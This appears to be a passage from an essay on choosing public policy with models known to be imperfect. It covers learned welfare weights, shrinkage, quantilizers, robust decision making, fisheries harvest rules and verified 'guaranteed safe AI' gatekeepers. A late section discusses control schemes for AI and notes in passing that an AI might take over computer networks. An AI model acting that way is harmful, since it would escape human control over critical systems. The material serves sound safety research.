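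The rule violates Arrow's third condition. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a sales tax to an income tax. Now add a third option, the same income tax with more paperwork. Everyone likes it less than the simple version, but the 40 supporters of the income tax still prefer it to the sales tax. The sales tax wins 60% of its comparisons against each version of the income tax. The simple income tax wins 40% against the sales tax and 100% against the version with more paperwork, so it comes first with an average of 70%. Without the third option, the sales tax would have won. An automated search that generates thousands of variants of some policies and only a few of others could therefore change the learned ranking without anyone changing their mind.

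Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a welfare function that penalizes inequality ranks the first higher. If researchers ask each person once, the answers split evenly, as they would if everybody were indifferent. If they ask each person twice, indifferent people will often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences will mostly repeat their answer. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population and then optimize any social welfare function.

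Strong assumptions can make even one question enough for a simpler goal. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of an option's features, with weights that differ from person to person. One question per person then suffices to estimate average welfare. The number of people required grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many people. Objectives that penalize inequality also require an estimate of how preferences vary between people.

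Without such assumptions, the possible loss is large. Suppose everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ now measure how reliably people choose the option that is better for them. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person answers once and $\eta$ is large, every method has a worst case in which the best option is worth about $\eta/2$ times as much as the method's choice. For the usual method, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. More reliable answers increase the possible loss because someone who always picks the better option gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

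### Learning from decisions

Governments' past decisions are another source of data. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a power-mean welfare function from a policymaker's choices between pairs of policies. If everyone's weight is known, the number of choices it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If it must learn the weights too, the number of choices grows slightly faster than the number of people, and Pardeshi and colleagues say that running their algorithm for a whole nation could take a prohibitive amount of computation. The algorithm also needs more choices if the policymaker makes mistakes, about four times as many if a quarter of the choices are wrong at random.

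The guarantees assume that the algorithm is given each person's welfare under each policy, so they cover combining people's welfare but not measuring it. They also assume that the policymaker's function belongs to this family. Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm with the estimated preferences of 18 people involved in a food-donation programme, but generated the policymaker's judgments from a formula. The algorithm recovered the formula more accurately as the data improved. Estimates of $p$ varied more when its true value was negative, the range in which the worst-off count most.

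Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, inferred values from a real programme. PROGRESA, which Mexico launched in 1997, paid cash to poor households and ranked them by a poverty score. A household may rank high because it would benefit more or because the government gives it more weight. If a programme chooses one group over another, all one can infer is that

$$w_1 b_1 \ge w_2 b_2$$

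where $w$ is a group's weight and $b$ its benefit. If the first group benefits twice as much, the choice is consistent with giving it only half the weight.

The government had introduced PROGRESA in randomly chosen villages first, so Björkegren and colleagues could estimate who benefited. Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar ones, but they also gained much more. Given these larger gains, the ranking implied a slightly lower weight for them than for other households. If the researchers had ignored the difference in gains, the ranking would have suggested strong favouritism.

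The method assumes that some characteristics, such as the mix of boys and girls in a household, affect how much the household benefits but not how much the government values it. It also assumes that any unmeasured effects are either zero or worth nothing to the government. If officials were wrong about who would benefit, the inferred weights may differ from the ones they intended.

Tax systems provide similar evidence. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, calculated the weights that would make the existing US income tax optimal, and found that a dollar for the poor counted roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar for the rich. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, found that the implied weights from 1971 to 2012 were high for people without work, small for low earners, and higher again around the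 median. It is hard to think of an ethical theory that would recommend this pattern. It may reflect the voting power of middle earners, or rules that different governments added without considering the whole system.

An AI system that imitated past decisions would copy such patterns, whether or not anyone could defend them. The power-mean family includes functions with $p$ above 1, which reward inequality, and a system might learn one of these if its data came from a government that favoured its richest supporters. Lockwood and Weinzierl's *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* studied American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and found that drawing moral criteria from policy was "not as straightforward as we might hope".

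### The case for explicit weights

The best reply to these doubts is that governments already weight people's interests, whether or not they say so. Layard and Oparina note that most evaluations based on life satisfaction count every point equally, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ at 0. Few of their survey respondents who understood the questions would agree with that. The weights in a learned function are at least explicit numbers, so critics can ask who supplied the data and what would change under other weights.

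Björkegren and colleagues show how this can improve a debate. Their calculations suggest that a government that cared only about school attendance should have given priority to richer households, and one that cared only about consumption should have favoured indigenous households. Politicians could then argue about how much schooling matters compared with consumption, rather than about a poverty score whose consequences few people understand. Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and found that the residents' stated priorities were similar to those implied by the programme. This is encouraging, though it does not show that either set of priorities is right.

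The reply is strongest for simple functions. Anyone can see how a ranking changes when $\alpha$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and a ministry can publish the value at which its preferred policy stops ranking first, such as 0.29 for Layard and Oparina's two programmes. A neural network that scores outcomes directly has no such number. Critics could give it pairs of invented policies and record which it scores higher. But they would have to think of the right pairs, and an optimizer may find a policy unlike any of them.

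## How to choose policies with models known to be wrong

Some remedies change how a government picks a policy from a model's scores, and others correct the policy after it takes effect. Nearly all reduce what the government would gain if the model were right.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Shrinkage moves each score towards the value one would expect without the model, and moves unreliable scores further. If policies of a certain kind are worth $m$ on average, a score of $s$ becomes

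$$m + r\,(s - m)$$

where $r$ is the fraction in the formula from Gao and colleagues, which is smaller when the model's errors vary more. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar policies, $m$ is 0, and $r$ is 1/2 for the familiar policies and 1/26 for the unfamiliar ones. The average top score among the unfamiliar policies falls from 7.9 to 0.3, and among the familiar ones from 3.5 to 1.75. The government then nearly always picks a familiar policy, and its choice is worth about 1.75 on average instead of 0.4.

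If all the scores are equally unreliable and $m$ is the same for every policy, shrinkage does not change the ranking of the policies. It therefore removes the disappointment caused by the optimizer's curse but does not reduce regret.

*Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Efron and Morris, 1977) applied shrinkage to 18 baseball players' batting averages after their first 45 turns at bat, moving each average towards the group's. This cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by a factor of about 3.5. But statisticians can calculate how much luck affects 45 turns at bat, whereas a modeller has to guess how wrong a model is about an untried policy. In the example where a model gave a harmful policy a score of 20, halving every score would still have left that policy on top.

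Machine-learning researchers use a related method, pessimistic optimization, for systems that have to learn from a fixed set of past data. They subtract a penalty $u$ from each score $s$, with larger penalties for policies further from the data, and choose the policy with the highest remainder. If no score is off by more than its penalty, then

$$W(\text{chosen}) \ge s(\text{chosen}) - u(\text{chosen}) \ge s(\text{best}) - u(\text{best}) \ge W(\text{best}) - 2u(\text{best})$$

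so regret is at most $2u(\text{best})$. It depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Without the penalty, regret could be as high as $u(\text{chosen}) + u(\text{best})$, and an optimizer tends to choose policies for which $u$ is large.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested a pessimistic method on simulated robots and video games. The method often scored two to five times as high as earlier methods that learned from fixed data.

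Past policies usually cover far fewer possibilities than games do. Chen and You note that data on classroom seating typically include only a small fraction of the possible plans, so a strict penalty would rule out almost every new plan. They assume instead that the same few characteristics predict friendships under every plan, which lets them estimate the value of plans that no teacher has tried. The size of any penalty then depends on that assumption too. An overconfident modeller will also make the penalties too small. In the first Swedish epidemic projection, even the lower end of the range was more than nine times the actual number of deaths.

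### Choosing at random from the better options

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a method that limits expected harm without an estimate of the model's error for each policy. A trusted source, such as a group of experienced officials, proposes many options. The model scores them, and the government picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Compared with picking at random from all the proposals, this makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely to be chosen, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as high.

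Suppose that one in a thousand of the officials' proposals is the harmful kind, with a score of 20 and a true value of −10, and that the rest are like the familiar policies. A government that chooses at random from the top-scoring 10% will pick a harmful policy 1% of the time, and its choice will be worth 1.1 on average. Choosing from only the top 1% raises the risk to 10% and lowers the average to about 0.7. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 such proposals gets −5.5 on average.

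To use quantilization, a government must know roughly how often the trusted source proposes something disastrous, but it doesn't have to locate the breaking point in advance, which Maier and colleagues consider impossible. The risk also accumulates. If each decision has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 decisions is 39%. If the model has no such gaps, the government gives up part of the gain, because its choice is worth about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the highest-scoring of 100 policies. The case for quantilization rests mainly on this mathematics, and a minister might find it hard to defend choosing between tax reforms by lot.

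### Comparing several models

A government with several models can score each policy in all of them. The table gives each policy's welfare gain over current policy in each model (the figures are invented). A policy's regret in a model is how far its gain falls below that of the best of the three policies in that model. The last column gives each policy's largest regret across the models.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
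|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 7 | −6 | 4 | −6 | 7 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Policy X has the highest average. A government that follows the maximin rule would choose Z, which has the best worst case. One that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose Y.

Maximin needs no probabilities, but the most pessimistic model can determine its choice. If someone adds a fourth model in which all three policies do harm, the maximin choice is to change nothing, however implausible that model is. Averaging, by contrast, requires someone to judge how likely each model is to be right. If Models 1 and 2 are equally likely, X has the highest expected gain when the probability of Model 3 is below 44%, Y when it is between 44% and 67%, and Z when it is above 67%. Officials who can't agree on a probability might still agree on which of these ranges it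 falls in.

The best evidence for comparing models comes from monetary policy, where simple interest-rate rules tuned in one model did well in others. Comparing models fails when they all share an error. A government would not have foreseen the growth in little-traded products even from the worst case among the three NAFTA models.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed plan and uses a model to look for conditions under which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. Officials first define their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. The officials then revise the plan or decide that a fix is not worth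 its cost, repeating the process until they are satisfied.

In 2005, a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if costs were at least 20% above the original best estimate, which happened in nearly 120 cases. Costs were that high only when three things coincided: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water seeping into the ground, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water. RAND then let the simulated agency compare supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This reduced failures to about 30 without changing the agency's initial actions. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases.

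All these failures are simulated, and a mechanism missing from the water model would be missing from all 200 cases. The large improvement from regular reviews also depends on the agency acting on them.

The method can also expose an assumption that decides the result. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 parameters and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Members of Congress could judge for themselves whether they would pay nothing, which RAND could not predict.

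Researchers have since discussed using the method with agent-based models of HIV, as in *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission*. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* takes a related approach that gives each model its own probabilities and looks for policies that are good enough across the models.

### Harvest rules tested on simulated fisheries

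Fisheries scientists have also tested rules that adjust the policy as new data arrive. *AMPLE*, which presents teaching software for fisheries managers, describes a management procedure as a combination of the data to collect, a way to estimate the state of the stock, and a harvest control rule that turns the estimate into a catch limit. In management strategy evaluation, scientists test such procedures on many simulated fisheries, which may differ in how fast the fish breed or how accurate the surveys are. Each simulated year, the computer generates imperfect survey data, applies the rule and removes the catch. Managers then adopt the procedure that best meets their goals across the simulations. According to Punt (2014), South Africa's anchovy fishery was the first to use this method to choose a real rule.

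A rule for setting catches can work even if the model of the fish stock is wrong. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes of fish grows by 10% a year, but scientists believe it grows by 20% and recommend a catch of 20,000 tonnes. With a fixed quota, the stock is gone in the eighth year. Suppose instead that the quota changes each year by twice the percentage change in the stock. The stock falls to 90,000 tonnes after one year, so the quota drops by 20% to 16,000. After eight years there are still 64,000 tonnes of fish, the quota is about 8,000 and the decline has nearly stopped. This happens without anyone correcting the growth rate, because the rule doesn't use it. The rule would also work if surveys always missed a third of the fish, since it uses only percentage changes.

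The southern bluefin tuna is a hard test for such rules. *A Review of the Southern Bluefin Tuna Fishery* (Hayes, 1997) reports that the fish take at least eight years to mature and can live for about 40. The countries that catch it set quotas through a commission, the CCSBT. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the members struggled for almost a decade to agree on a quota because the stock estimates were so uncertain. In 2002 they began to develop a rule for setting it instead. *Salvaged pearls* (2008) calls this first attempt "floundering". In 2006 it emerged that fishing fleets had under-reported their catches, an error that every simulated fishery based on the official figures would have shared.

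By 2010 the spawning stock of southern bluefin tuna had fallen to about 5% of its level before fishing began, according to CCSBT. In 2011 the commission adopted a tested rule, aiming to roughly quadruple the stock by 2035, according to World Fishing's *Agreement reached to rebuild SBT*. In its 2026 assessment, CCSBT estimates the stock's capacity to reproduce at 28% of the unfished level, up from 23% in 2023. The current target is an even chance of exceeding 30% by 2035, and CCSBT expects to reach that target by 2028.

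The recovery is good evidence that the rule is workable, but the rule did not cause all of it. The commission had already cut quotas in 2006 and 2009, and the number of young fish had been rising for four years when it adopted the rule. Fish that first spawned in 2019 had hatched by 2011, before the rule set any quota, so the rule could have contributed only by letting more of them survive.

Because the commission's simulations may be wrong, scientists check each year whether new data fall within the range that contained 95% of the simulated results. If the data fall outside it, the scientists can declare "exceptional circumstances" and advise changing the quota. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions*, found all the data within range, though the 2024 catch rate of Japanese boats was only just inside. The check was weaker for one type of data, because the scientists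 could not retrieve the 2019 simulations and instead used a 2023 model, which had the benefit of later data. In 2026 the scientists declared exceptional circumstances because the catch rate for 2025 was above the range. They judged the risk to the stock low and kept the recommended quota of 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. That is 3,000 tonnes more than the previous quota, the largest increase the rule allows.

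Such rules take a lot of work to develop. According to *How to Efficiently Craft a Management Procedure*, the process has taken between one year and a decade. The rules also need new data to keep working. In 2019, the commission had to replace its first rule because the aerial survey the rule relied on had ended.

### Staged trials

A government can also try a policy in a few places and compare them with others, as Mexico did by starting its cash payments to poor families in randomly chosen villages. If the results are bad, the government can withdraw the policy. A trial can reveal errors that all the models share, because it does not depend on any of them.

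But trials can easily miss moderate harm. Suppose a policy lowers employment by one percentage point, and employment in comparable regions varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of four points. With ten trial regions and ten comparison regions, the estimated effect has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the trial would probably miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the government would need about 250 regions in each group.

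Slow effects are even harder to deal with. If a new pension rule leads people to save too little, the first clear evidence may come when they retire, too late for them to save more. Reversing a policy does not bring back extinct species or remove carbon dioxide already in the air. A local trial also leaves out national effects on wages and prices, and firms may respond differently to a tax cut if they expect it to end with the trial.

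Early indicators can shorten the wait. The tuna commission tracks the number of two-year-old fish, at least six years before they can breed. This works because biologists can predict the number of adult fish from the number of young ones. A government that wanted a similar indicator for pensions would need a reliable model of how saving at 30 affects income at 70.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's actions before they take effect. A world model describes what the actions would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. For an AI that plans tax policy, the specification might require a less than one in a thousand chance that the poverty rate rises above 15%.

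The approach has two features that would help with policy. First, the specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, so there is no reward for pushing further once it has. Second, where nobody can predict how people will behave, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe under all of them. This resembles maximin and has the same drawback, since a set wide enough to include how people will actually behave may rule out every plan.

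The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple way to allow for it. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will do so in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1% a week, the formula gives 95% after a year and 59% after ten years. Using it requires knowing $\epsilon$, and modellers have often been too confident. A proof rules out mistakes in reasoning from the model to its conclusions, but most failures of trade, climate and epidemic models came from the models themselves or their inputs. For example, the officials who relied on a model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce could have had a valid proof that their quotas were safe.

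Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, and that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to make them explicit in a model. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The point about explicit assumptions is sound. The last argument is weaker for social policy, because an AI system might be able to take over computer networks without being able to predict how a tax reform affects wages. They concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate enough models of the world economy by hand, and would then have to use machine learning.

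*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model for controlling AI must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that the model must not be a neural network, because nobody could prove that a neural network has the required properties. If both papers are right, an economy is too complex to model by hand and a neural network is too opaque to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest instead that AI write models as readable programs that experts can audit. A good fit to data would not be enough to approve such a model because, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, predictive accuracy alone does not guarantee safety.

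Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that it originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement had become less likely, so the programme had moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

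This approach suits software better than society, because a program's code specifies much of what it will do. For epidemics and macroeconomics, Ammann says the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could show that a model's parts do not contradict one another, but a consistent model can still leave out a mechanism. The programme also plans tools that compare incoming data with the model while a system is running, much as the tuna scientists do every year.

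### Caution and the status quo

Most of these methods favour policies that resemble past ones, because those have the most data. But a familiar policy can become dangerous when conditions change. For example, people have burned fossil fuels for two centuries but have no experience with the warming that burning more would cause. Cautious assumptions in a model can also backfire, as the cost floors for solar power did.

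A government can reduce this bias by testing the status quo in the same way as the alternatives. RAND did this when it compared renewing the insurance guarantee with doing nothing and letting it lapse. Letting it lapse turned out to be expensive under most assumptions, although it had been thought cheap.

### Models and unaided judgment

A flawed model may still be better than the judgment that would replace it. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting the same outcomes, mostly people's health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of these predictions were about individuals, and researchers had many past cases to use. Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political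 Judgment*, studied predictions closer to those needed for national policy. He collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts and found that simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate.

These results, like the record on trade and solar power, favour simple formulas fitted to data. They give weaker support to large simulation models, which simple formulas have also beaten. They also compare forecasts, and a better forecaster does not always choose better policies.

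Fisheries offer some evidence about decision rules. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), years of traditional management had failed to stop the decline of southern bluefin tuna before its managers began to develop a rule. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* compared fisheries for bottom-dwelling fish along the west coast of North America. Stocks under harvest control rules with a lower limit on stock size stayed closer to their targets and were less likely to overshoot them. Most of these stocks were in the United States, where the law stops fishing that targets a stock once its estimated size falls below the limit. In British Columbia, managers and the fisheries minister have more discretion. The regions also differ in other ways, so the rules may not fully explain the results.
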